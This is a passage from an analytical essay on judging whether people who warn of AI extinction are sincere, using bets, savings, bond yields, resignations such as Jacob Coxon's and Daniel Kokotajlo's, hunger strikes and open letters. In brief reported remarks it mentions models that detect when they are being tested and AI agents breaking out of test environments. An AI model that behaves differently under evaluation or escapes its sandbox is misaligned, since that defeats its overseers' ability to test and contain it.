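Camping's followers stuck to their professed belief when money was at stake, but supporters of political parties are less consistent. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions about the economy in ways that favor their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered some respondents small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap between the parties shrank sharply. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported a similar result in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015). They found that an on-screen appeal for accuracy also narrowed the gap, so some people had apparently been answering to support their party rather than to say what they believed.

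Later researchers doubted that partisans are mostly pretending. Paying for correct answers is a flawed test of sincerity because it rewards people for guessing what the survey's author thinks. A voter who distrusts official statistics can still give the official figure to earn a dollar. Adam Berinsky's *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018) tested other ways of discouraging insincere answers about political rumours and found little sign that people were only pretending to believe them. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that substantial differences between the parties remained even when people were paid for correct answers. When people could look up information first, partisans still favoured congenial sources, even though they would earn more by being right. At least part of the gap therefore seems to be real disagreement.

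Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about extinction, since the answer would come too late for anyone to collect. They can pay for correct answers to nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by next summer. If a speaker's forecasts became much milder when money depended on them, that would suggest she had been voicing support for a side rather than saying what she believed. But she could forecast the next year of AI progress honestly and still be insincere about where she thinks it will lead.

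### Bets on the end of the world

Suppose someone who expects human extinction is offered an ordinary bet on it, which the loser pays afterwards. She pays if humanity survives, but if it goes extinct, nobody is left to pay her and she couldn't spend the money anyway. She should refuse such a bet even if she is 99% sure of extinction, so her refusal is no evidence that she doubts it.

The sceptic therefore has to pay first. The believer spends the money while she can, and repays more than she received if the world survives. In 2017 Caplan, the economist who thinks hawks lack the proper mood, made such a bet with Yudkowsky. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still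 living on the Earth's surface, so the bet doesn't cover a permanent loss of control that people survive.

It is tempting to infer that Yudkowsky's credence was at least 50%, since he took $100 in return for a promise of $200. But the repayment is due 13 years later, and $200 in 13 years is worth less than $200 today. If r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, Yudkowsky gains when

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

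p > 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. The table gives the lowest credence at which each man gains, assuming the second bet runs for three and three-quarter years.

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky (2017) | Colburn (2026) |
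|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | any credence | 29% |

The relevant rate is whatever the believer could earn on the money or would pay for a similar loan. At 5.5%, $100 grows to $200 in 13 years, so Yudkowsky could have invested Caplan's money, repaid him in full and lost nothing. Caplan says he sees the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. An observer who doesn't know what rate Yudkowsky could get can't tell whether accepting the bet required a credence of 50% or only 6%.

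Yudkowsky's motive makes the bet even harder to interpret. The agreed terms describe him as trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets in order to save the world. This is presumably at least half a joke, but the calculation assumes that Yudkowsky is trying to make money, which he isn't if he hopes to lose. Also, $100 is small enough for either of them to spend on publicity or fun.

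Colburn's bet is more informative. He has to repay double in under four years, which amounts to borrowing at about 20% a year after inflation. Unless he had no cheaper way to borrow, or wanted to draw attention to the cause, he probably thinks extinction by 2030 is quite likely.

According to Caplan, nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017. That is weak evidence about the many people who say they fear AI. Someone with a credence of 10% would lose by accepting Colburn's terms at any rate in the table. The bet is in effect a loan, so it appeals mainly to people who are short of cash. Even a person who is nearly certain has little use for the money if she has savings, because she can spend those before 2030.

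### Saving, borrowing and selling short

In the same post, Caplan says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He says people who took the pessimistic view seriously obviously would. A common version of this complaint is that pessimists should at least stop paying into their pensions.

Most people who fear an AI catastrophe still have reason to save for retirement. If someone sees a 10% chance of catastrophe before she retires, a dollar saved for retirement is worth about a tenth less to her than to someone who sees no chance. Over ten years, that is equivalent to losing about one percentage point of interest a year. A fund that pays 5% is then about as attractive to her as a fund that pays 4% is to someone without her fears, and people do save at 4%. Ordinary impatience varies between people by much more than one percentage point a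 year, so an observer who knew only how much each person saved couldn't identify the worried ones.

The complaint is stronger against people who are more certain. A 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years is equivalent to losing nearly 7 percentage points of interest a year, and a 90% chance is equivalent to losing about 21. At 90%, an unsecured loan at 15% looks cheap, and someone who professes that figure while paying the maximum into a pension needs to explain why.

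Someone who thinks humanity has only a one in ten chance of survival may still have reasons to save rather than borrow and spend. Few lenders will give a large sum to a person with no plan to repay it. The chance of survival also matters, because bankruptcy at sixty would hurt her much more than an extra holiday now would please her. If she hopes to prevent the catastrophe, she may want savings so that she can leave a job or fund her own work. Another argument comes from card games, where a player in a losing position should assume that the next cards will be good, because her choice of play matters only if they are. A believer who plans for the futures in which humanity survives is following the same advice. But this argument would excuse any amount of saving, however likely she thought catastrophe was, so it deserves little weight as evidence that she is sincere.

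Some people who expect AI to transform the economy have a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which AI takes over people's work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives, so households compete to build wealth beforehand. An AI researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that her salary will disappear could reasonably save more than her neighbours.

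Evidence about AI researchers' own savings is mostly anecdotal. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't pay into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. He is among the most pessimistic people in the field, so the arithmetic would lead one to expect this. His claim is also self-reported, and it fits the warning he was promoting. A few such remarks can't show how the many more researchers who put the risk at 5% or 20% behave.

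The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict doom by asking whether they are shorting the market. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back later at a lower price. The reasoning is that if AI is about to destroy civilisation, shares are overpriced, and people who know this could make a fortune by shorting them.

But if extinction came as a surprise, share prices would never fall, and short sellers would die with everyone else before making a profit. They gain only if other investors take fright while there is still time to spend the winnings. Suppose that a believer sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, and thinks that in half of those cases the market will halve in value well beforehand. Suppose also that shares rise by 7% if there is no catastrophe. For each $100 she sells short, she can expect

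0.05 × $50 + 0.05 × $0 − 0.90 × $7 = −$3.80

On these invented figures, she would need a credence of about 22% to break even. She would do worse if excitement about AI drove prices up first, since brokers demand more money as a short seller's losses grow and may close the position before she is proved right. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, find it unclear even whether share prices should rise or fall. Fear of extinction lowers them, while the prospect of rapid growth may raise or lower them, because it brings both larger future profits and higher interest rates.

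Cowen's question is a fair challenge to people who predict a visible crisis, such as a crash in which frightened investors sell AI stocks years before the end. People who expect this could profit from being right, and if they haven't tried to, it is reasonable to ask why. The question doesn't work for people who expect the danger to arrive without much warning.

### What interest rates reveal about investors

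Chow and colleagues think that interest rates are a better guide than share prices to what investors believe. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases they will lend only at a higher rate. In a simple textbook version,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth rate

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as people get richer. If γ is 2 and every investor saw a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, real interest rates would be about one percentage point higher than otherwise. If they all expected growth of 30% a year, the benchmark that Chow and colleagues use for a benign AI boom, rates would rise by something like 50 points. Ordinary rates are therefore strong evidence that investors as a whole don't expect such a boom, but only weak evidence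 that they see no danger.

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing interest rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth there. Higher rates tended to precede faster growth, and forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, where they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong. Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can try to profit by borrowing or by betting that rates will rise.

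Many economists doubt the first step. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings mainly larger amounts of familiar goods, an extra dollar will matter less in a richer future. But if it brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people might still want to save for them.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors had come to think a boom or extinction more likely, yields (the interest rates the bonds pay at their market price) should have risen. They fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and were still lower six weeks later.

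To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the many kinds of bond they had examined, they found that random dates would produce so large a change about 4% of the time over the three weeks on either side of a release, and 13% of the time over six weeks on either side. They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where forecasters had moved their expected date for general AI closer, and hardly moved around the other 13. Random dates would match the fall around the 17 less than 1% of the time over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one. A test that doesn't treat the release dates as random gave weaker results, and the fall is no longer statistically significant if certain sets of two or three dates are left out.

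The fall is hard to interpret. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, where an extreme outcome is extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to a drop of nearly 3 points in the yearly chance. It is unclear why unexpectedly capable models would make investors think extreme outcomes so much less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi don't insist on this reading.

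A change in the perceived chance of extinction can't fully explain the changes in bond prices. If humanity died out before an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one matured on the same day, both would be worthless to investors. A change in the chance of extinction therefore moves both prices in the same proportion and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But the ratio shifted for bonds with long maturities, which means that investors had also changed their minds about futures in which people survive.

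The fall could even be compatible with a coming boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a later paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. In the mechanism Andrews and Farboodi describe, the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, while those who rely on wages or hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so have more reason to save. They also consider that AI may make the rich richer and that the rich may save more of what they get. Faster growth could also make government debt safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

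In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Bond prices do seem to react to AI, which suggests that some investors take it seriously. But economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields, so they can't use yields to measure anyone's fear of extinction. Even a perfect measure would reflect the combined opinion of everyone who trades bonds, and most of those traders aren't the people issuing the warnings.

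### Executives who hold on to their options

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred the beliefs of individual chief executives from when they exercised their stock options. Companies often pay executives partly in these options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price for a number of years. Ordinary investors usually do best to wait before exercising an option, since they can sell it or hedge against a fall. Executives generally can't do either, and their salaries and reputations already depend on the same company. A cautious executive should therefore exercise his options once they are worth enough, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate treated executives who persistently failed to do this as unusually confident in their companies.

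The measure predicted how those executives ran their businesses. They invested heavily when the company had plenty of cash and held back when they would have had to raise money from outsiders, as one might expect of people who think the market undervalues their shares. Malmendier and Tate argue that the executives weren't holding on because of good private information, since on average they didn't profit by waiting. Another possible explanation, that some of them simply liked risk, is harder to rule out.

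This is one of the better examples of inferring a belief from conduct, because the executives had a lot of their own money at stake and the researchers could check the inference against other decisions. One might naturally apply the same reasoning to the head of an AI company. If he says that AI may kill everyone but keeps all his shares and options, he may seem not to mean it.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose that his holding will be worth H if humanity survives, and that a mixed portfolio bought with the same money would be worth D. His credence in extinction is p, and neither investment is worth anything if it happens. He compares

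(1 − p) × H with (1 − p) × D

and p makes no difference to which is larger. The ratio of bond prices stays the same when the chance of extinction changes for exactly this reason. If he thinks that AI will either kill everyone or make his company enormously valuable, he should keep the shares at a credence of 1% or of 50%.

An AI executive's decision to keep his AI stock is evidence about whether he expects disasters short of extinction. If he expected an accident to lead governments to shut down his industry, he would have good reason to sell, because AI companies would lose more than other companies. Fear of extinction would instead affect whether he keeps his wealth for later or uses it now, for example by spending it on himself or giving it to people who are trying to prevent the catastrophe. Hoarding the money would be odd if he were nearly certain that the end was close, but ordinary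 at the 10% or 20% probability that people in his position usually state.

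## Resignations, forgone pay and protest

An executive who keeps his AI shares reveals little about whether he fears extinction. Employees who give up shares to leave make a different choice, as do people who sign protest letters or go on hunger strike. What such an act reveals depends on what the person gave up, how much of their wealth it was, what they expected when they decided, and what they gained. It also depends on whether another explanation fits as well as belief does.

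### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, at the two companies for three years. According to CTV News, he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because he considered it more cautious, and was now leaving the industry.

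Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI. Mills doesn't report the value of those shares or of the Anthropic shares he gave up, and International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* says only that he reportedly gave up substantial compensation, so we can't say what fraction of his wealth he sacrificed.

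The timing of Coxon's resignation is more informative than the resignation itself. Anyone who leaves a company gives up the shares due in later years, but Coxon, unlike an ordinary leaver, also gave up the first instalment. If the shares vested evenly over four years, as is common in technology companies, that instalment was an eighth of the total. Someone who was merely bored or had a better offer would normally have waited until November to collect it. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares.

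However, leaving early also made his warning more persuasive. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* had reported the resignation as a bombshell, and a day later NDTV contrasted Coxon with people who wait until their money is safe before raising the alarm. If he expected this reaction, he might have deliberately given up the instalment to get it. That is possible, but it would mean he valued credibility with strangers more than an eighth of his shares, and it seems more likely that he wanted to leave.

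He could fear AI and still value his shares. International Business Times Australia quotes him as fearing that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", which would have left him about a year to sell some shares and spend the money. Giving them up therefore cost him nearly as much as it would have cost a sceptic. By his account, he resigned because he couldn't be part of the work any more. Nobody knows how much he minded taking part, so his resignation can't be used to estimate how likely he thought a loss of control was.

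#### What he had and had not seen

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, since a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He said researchers now deal every day with models that detect when they are being tested. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he quit because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, rather than because of any single breakthrough.

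Coxon calls the company irresponsible for taking part in the race at all. Common Dreams quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that he didn't want to join an industry-wide rush to build systems that can improve themselves. He could object to that even though he saw no safety measure sacrificed in the four months he watched the company.

These admissions count slightly in favor of his sincerity. A man who mainly wanted attention might have hinted at a hidden disaster, but Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because, he says, he revealed no company secrets. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private. The admissions also limit what listeners can learn from him, since his resignation is evidence of how he judged facts that were already largely public.

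#### What he gained

Coxon became famous within days of publishing his post. Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views after two days in *But he fails to answer the most essential question*. Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting. He said he might next write independent commentary on AI or work for an auditor or regulator, and Gizmodo remarks that he surely had more choices than a week earlier.

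Coxon could not have counted on so much attention. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023 without reaching so many readers. Coxon told Hindustan Times that the response surprised him, and he credits the timing, since AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer. But he must have expected some attention, because he had arranged an exclusive with a national newspaper.

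Coxon says he first decided only to leave, and then realised that the resignation itself could be useful. If so, the wish for publicity affected how he left but was not his reason for leaving. Hindustan Times adds that he decided on his own before seeking advice from friends and from people in AI safety, who then helped to spread his statements. Some of their organisations' funders have links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and AI enthusiasts see the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation. Both versions rest heavily on what the people involved say about themselves. But even a coordinated campaign would not show that Coxon was insincere, because people who believe in a danger have good reason to organise.

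His remaining OpenAI shares could bias him in either direction, because he profits if talk of extinction makes AI companies seem more valuable and loses money if it leads to pauses and regulation. He may also have been more willing than most people to change careers. He had tried commodity trading and taken a gap year before joining OpenAI, and an acquaintance remembers him considering several paths. Leaving after four months may have been a smaller sacrifice for him than for somebody who had spent ten years becoming an AI researcher.

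Since resigning, Coxon has given interviews to newspapers, magazines and television, including one to Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council that humanity would probably lose control of AI if the industry stayed on its current course, and that extinction was possible (Boursorama, *Intelligence artificielle : les créateurs de modèles ne savent pas comment les empêcher*, 2026). He called on the leading companies to slow down. He has kept to the same message for a month, as he would if he believed it, but that message also made him famous.

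### Daniel Kokotajlo

Coxon told Hindustan Times that he took note when members of OpenAI's safety team left, including Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

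When the terms became public in May 2024, they caused an outcry. OpenAI dropped them and said that it would not take vested shares from anyone. In the end, Kokotajlo apparently lost none of his. Critics sometimes treat this as though he had sacrificed nothing, but he had to decide before he knew the outcome. What counts as evidence of his beliefs is the loss he expected:

expected loss = probability that the company takes the shares × their share of his wealth

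If he thought there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would enforce its terms, his expected loss was 0.8 × 85% = 68% of his family's wealth. If he had known that OpenAI would back down, refusing would have cost him nothing and shown very little. There is no sign that he knew, so his refusal still shows he was willing to lose the money, even though he ended up keeping it.

Losing a large share of one's wealth hurts disproportionately more than losing a small share. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about as much as the last. Losing 85% amounts to about 2.7 halvings and losing 5% to about 0.07, so the larger loss hurts about 37 times as much, although it is only 17 times as big.

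Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is also easier to interpret than most resignations. He could have signed, left OpenAI with his shares and started another career. Refusing gained him mainly the freedom to criticise the company, so boredom or a better offer can't explain it. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at about 70%, and expected very powerful systems within a few years. Someone who believes this has less use for shares in the distant future and more reason to speak out.

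Kokotajlo might have refused for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Some people won't sign away their right to speak, whatever their employer does. He might also have wanted the prominence he has since gained. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, and journalists take him seriously partly because he refused. But in the spring of 2024 he was a little-known researcher with no assurance of this, so fame seems an unlikely motive.

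His case is good evidence that he believed OpenAI's conduct posed some serious danger, but it doesn't show whether he put the probability at 70% or 20%. If criticising the company could cost people most of their savings, the silence of former colleagues who also left is almost no evidence that they were less worried than he was.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could talk openly about his worries, as Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* recounts. His financial sacrifice was probably small. He was 75 and had worked at Google for about ten years, after it paid $44 million for a company he had founded with two of his students. He also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so retirement explains his departure about as well as fear does.

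After he resigned, Hinton said that a part of him regretted his life's work. A retired scientist with his reputation could have spent his remaining years accepting praise, and people are usually reluctant to think that their greatest achievement may be a disaster. His warnings are therefore better evidence of his belief than his resignation is, even though they cost him no money. He could have wanted more attention, but he was already the best-known person in the field.

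Hinton said that Google had acted very responsibly, so, like Coxon, he wasn't accusing his employer of misconduct. His departure also doesn't show what other scientists of his generation believe. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. All three know the technology well, but LeCun regards fears of extinction as badly exaggerated, so it is risky to infer a profession's views from the one member who is in the news.

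### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. Reichstadter continued for about a month, and the two men in London stopped sooner.

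A hunger strike is a useful test of belief because a month without food is as unpleasant and dangerous for a billionaire as for anybody else. Each further day adds to the hardship and danger, so a long strike is stronger evidence than a short one. Strikers can stop whenever they like, and someone who only wanted to appear on the news would have been tempted to stop once the reporters had gone. But Trazzi stopped for the sake of his health, so how long someone lasts can depend on how well their body copes as well as on how strongly they believe.

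The protest brought the strikers publicity, which Trazzi, who makes films and interviews about AI, could perhaps use in his work, but that seems too small a benefit to explain a hunger strike. A better alternative explanation is that some people are unusually willing to suffer for whatever cause they take up. In 2022 Reichstadter climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's ruling on abortion. He may believe just as firmly that AI is dangerous, but his hunger strike can't show that he thinks extinction is more likely than someone who protests less does.

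The strikers didn't work for the companies, so their conduct isn't evidence of what employees privately think or of any special knowledge. They had read the same public arguments as everyone else and taken them unusually seriously.

### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, so the signatories had inside knowledge. But their employers had endorsed the letter, which makes signing it weaker evidence of what they believed. Employees risk losing a promotion or a job when they sign a letter that management dislikes, but signing one that management has endorsed may even help them.

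Suppose that without an endorsement 20% of believers and 2% of non-believers would sign, and that with one 60% and 40% would. (These figures are invented.) Then:

likelihood ratio of a signature without the endorsement = 0.20 / 0.02 = 10

likelihood ratio of a signature with the endorsement = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

For a listener who starts at 50%, a signature on the unapproved letter would raise the probability that the signer is a believer to 91%, while a signature on the approved one would raise it to only 60%. The approved letter collects far more names, but each is much weaker evidence of belief. Not signing the approved letter is slightly stronger evidence of disbelief, because fewer believers have a reason to hold back. It would lower the probability to about 40%, compared with 45% for the unapproved letter.

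Unlike a single resignation, a letter can show how many people will put their names to a view. If half the staff of a company signs, the view is plainly respectable there, even if many signatories hold it loosely. Such wide endorsement makes each signature poor evidence of belief, but it may also reassure employees who were afraid to speak, and so make later conversations more honest.

### Comparing the cases

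| Case | What they gave up | Share of wealth | What they expected | What they gained | Rival explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 2026 | Unvested Anthropic shares and his job | Unknown; he kept OpenAI shares | To lose the shares and attract some attention | Sudden fame and a wider choice of jobs | He wanted a public role or a new career |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Nothing in the end, but he risked his vested OpenAI shares | About 85% of his family's wealth | Probably to lose them | Freedom to criticise OpenAI, and later prominence | He objected to gagging agreements on principle |
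| Hinton, 2023 | His job at Google, at 75 | Probably small | To speak freely in retirement | A larger public audience | He was ready to retire |
| Hunger strikers, 2025 | Food and perhaps their health | Not a financial sacrifice | Pain, with little hope of success | Publicity | They would suffer for many causes |
| Signatories, 2026 | Very little | None | Their employers' approval | Perhaps goodwill at work | They went along with colleagues |

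Kokotajlo's refusal seems to be the best evidence of belief among the financial sacrifices. He risked the most relative to what he had, and he could have avoided the risk by signing his name. A reasonable guess at its likelihood ratio might be 10. Coxon's sacrifice might deserve 4, though he is harder to judge because his finances are unknown and his rewards were considerable. Hinton's departure alone might deserve 1.5. The hunger strikes could deserve 10 or more, but mostly as evidence that the strikers believe AI is very dangerous, since it seems unlikely that someone would starve for a month over a danger he didn't believe in.

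### The thousands who stay

Newspapers report resignations but rarely cover the employees who stay. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and its departing critics may not be typical of those who stay, even if they are all sincere. Employees are more likely to resign publicly if they are more alarmed, more willing to make sacrifices or have less to lose, so those who do will sound more worried than the average employee.

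It is therefore hard to infer colleagues' beliefs from a resignation. The number of resignations depends both on how many employees fear a catastrophe and on how willing they are to resign over it. Suppose that one employee in a company of 5,300 resigns in protest each year. We would expect that if 5% of the staff (265 people) feared a catastrophe and one in 265 of them resigned over it, but also if 60% (3,180 people) feared one and one in 3,180 resigned.

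A second departure is weaker evidence than it seems if the two people know each other. Coxon and two of his five teammates on a British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, went on to work for AI companies. One of those teammates, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He later wrote that humanity "may not survive this". The two men may have reached their conclusions separately, but they had read and heard many of the same arguments, so an observer who counted them as independent witnesses would be overconfident.

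Coxon said that AI researchers privately share his fear, but statements from his colleagues themselves are better evidence of what they believe. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees agreed with his post. One was Hubinger, the alignment leader who put the risk of extinction above 10%. Neither had resigned, and both had more to lose than Coxon by embarrassing the company. But they too chose to speak up, and employees who thought Coxon was wrong had good reasons to keep quiet, since a public argument with a popular former colleague would have been unwelcome.

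### What speaking out pays

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argues that warning about AI is good marketing for the person who does it. People who resign from AI companies can expect well-known podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI. He says people should consider these rewards when judging those who warn, though the rewards don't invalidate the warnings. He also doubts that the warnings are marketing for the companies, which could lose a lot from any pause.

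Kantrowitz is right that the rewards exist, but they discredit a critic only if the reward expected beforehand would have tempted a non-believer. Suppose that one departing critic in twenty becomes famous, which is worth 1,000 to that person, and that the others get interviews and contacts worth 50. (The figures are invented.) Then:

expected reward = 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 50 = 97.5

After the event, the famous critic appears to have been paid 1,000 for speaking, but the prospect was worth less than a tenth of that when the critic decided to speak. Judging the decision by its outcome therefore exaggerates the reward. The same mistake hides the cost of Kokotajlo's decision when people say he gave up nothing because he kept his shares.

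If Coxon's success persuades other employees that the chance of fame is one in five, the expected reward for speaking out rises to 240, and some non-believers may find it tempting. Boursorama reports that several current and former employees have expressed similar concerns since he did. They may all be sincere, and some were probably relieved that somebody else had gone first. But an employee who gave a warning in October 2026 could expect to lose less than one who did so in August, so the later warning is slightly weaker evidence of what that person believes.

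The rewards also depend on which audience a critic wants to please. A former employee who hopes to work for an AI safety organisation has a reason to sound worried, while one who hopes to return to a large laboratory has a reason to sound moderate. Observers tend to notice the first incentive and overlook the second, but career interests may explain why one person leaves silently as well as why another gives many interviews.

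### Believers who stay

Some believers stay because they hope to make the technology safer, and Hubinger is the obvious example. He said publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. If he thinks his research helps, he may think resigning would mean abandoning his duty.

This excuse can justify almost anything because the stakes are so large. With about 8 billion people alive, an employee who thinks her work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million can expect to save 8,000 lives by staying. An employee who thinks a public resignation would make a pause slightly more likely can do a similar calculation and conclude that he must leave. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, so neither will find out if they are wrong.

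The excuse is more convincing from someone who studies how to control models than from someone who makes them more capable. Will DePue, who worked with Coxon at OpenAI, described pretraining as "building the brain", which someone else then teaches how to behave. Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, and continued after a friend urged him to stop because the work might endanger the world.

That history shows the risk of inferring what people believe from the fact that they stay. Coxon had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, as a schoolboy, and he says he worried about the problem while he was at OpenAI. DePue remembers him as a "normal researcher". In 2024, an observer who looked only at Coxon's conduct would have thought him unconcerned. Coxon says he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they needed to, so those years felt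 like a warm-up. He may be remembering himself too favorably, since people don't like to admit they ignored a danger. But a sincere believer with an ordinary job might make the same assumption, and thousands of his former colleagues may be making it now.

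## Motivated reasoning and self-deception

Coxon's assumption that governments would slow AI down if they had to was convenient, because it let him keep an interesting and well-paid job without feeling that he was endangering anybody. He may well have believed it. In motivated reasoning, a person's wish to reach a conclusion steers their reasoning towards it. In self-deception, a person comes to sincerely hold a convenient belief against the evidence they have.

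Someone who has talked himself into a belief will therefore pass every test of sincerity described so far, even if he would have reached much the same belief on different evidence.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda gives the standard account of how this happens. She distinguishes people who want the right answer, whatever it is, from those who want a particular answer. The second group still try to be rational. They look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find one. The bias affects what they search for. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, and think of reasons her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

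People also judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. In a 1987 study, Kunda had students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, who were not at risk according to the article.

According to Kunda, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. An engineer can't easily persuade herself that a model passed a test it plainly failed. But well-informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost nothing to more than 50%, so anyone can find a respectable argument for the estimate that suits them. Motivated reasoning should therefore distort insiders' views about extinction much more than their reports of what current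 models can do.

Kunda takes seriously an objection that critics raised to this research in the 1970s. They argued that people might draw self-serving conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. An engineer who has spent ten years seeing hard work solve technical problems may expect it to solve the problem of controlling AI too, even if she earned nothing from AI. To answer the objection, researchers have to randomly assign people a stake in a conclusion and see whether their beliefs shift toward it.

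### Plaintiffs and defendants

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in the 1990s with the case file from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other played the defendant. Both read the same documents and knew that they had. Each privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the file, and earned a small bonus for a close guess. The pairs then tried to agree on a settlement, and the longer they took, the more money they lost to legal costs.

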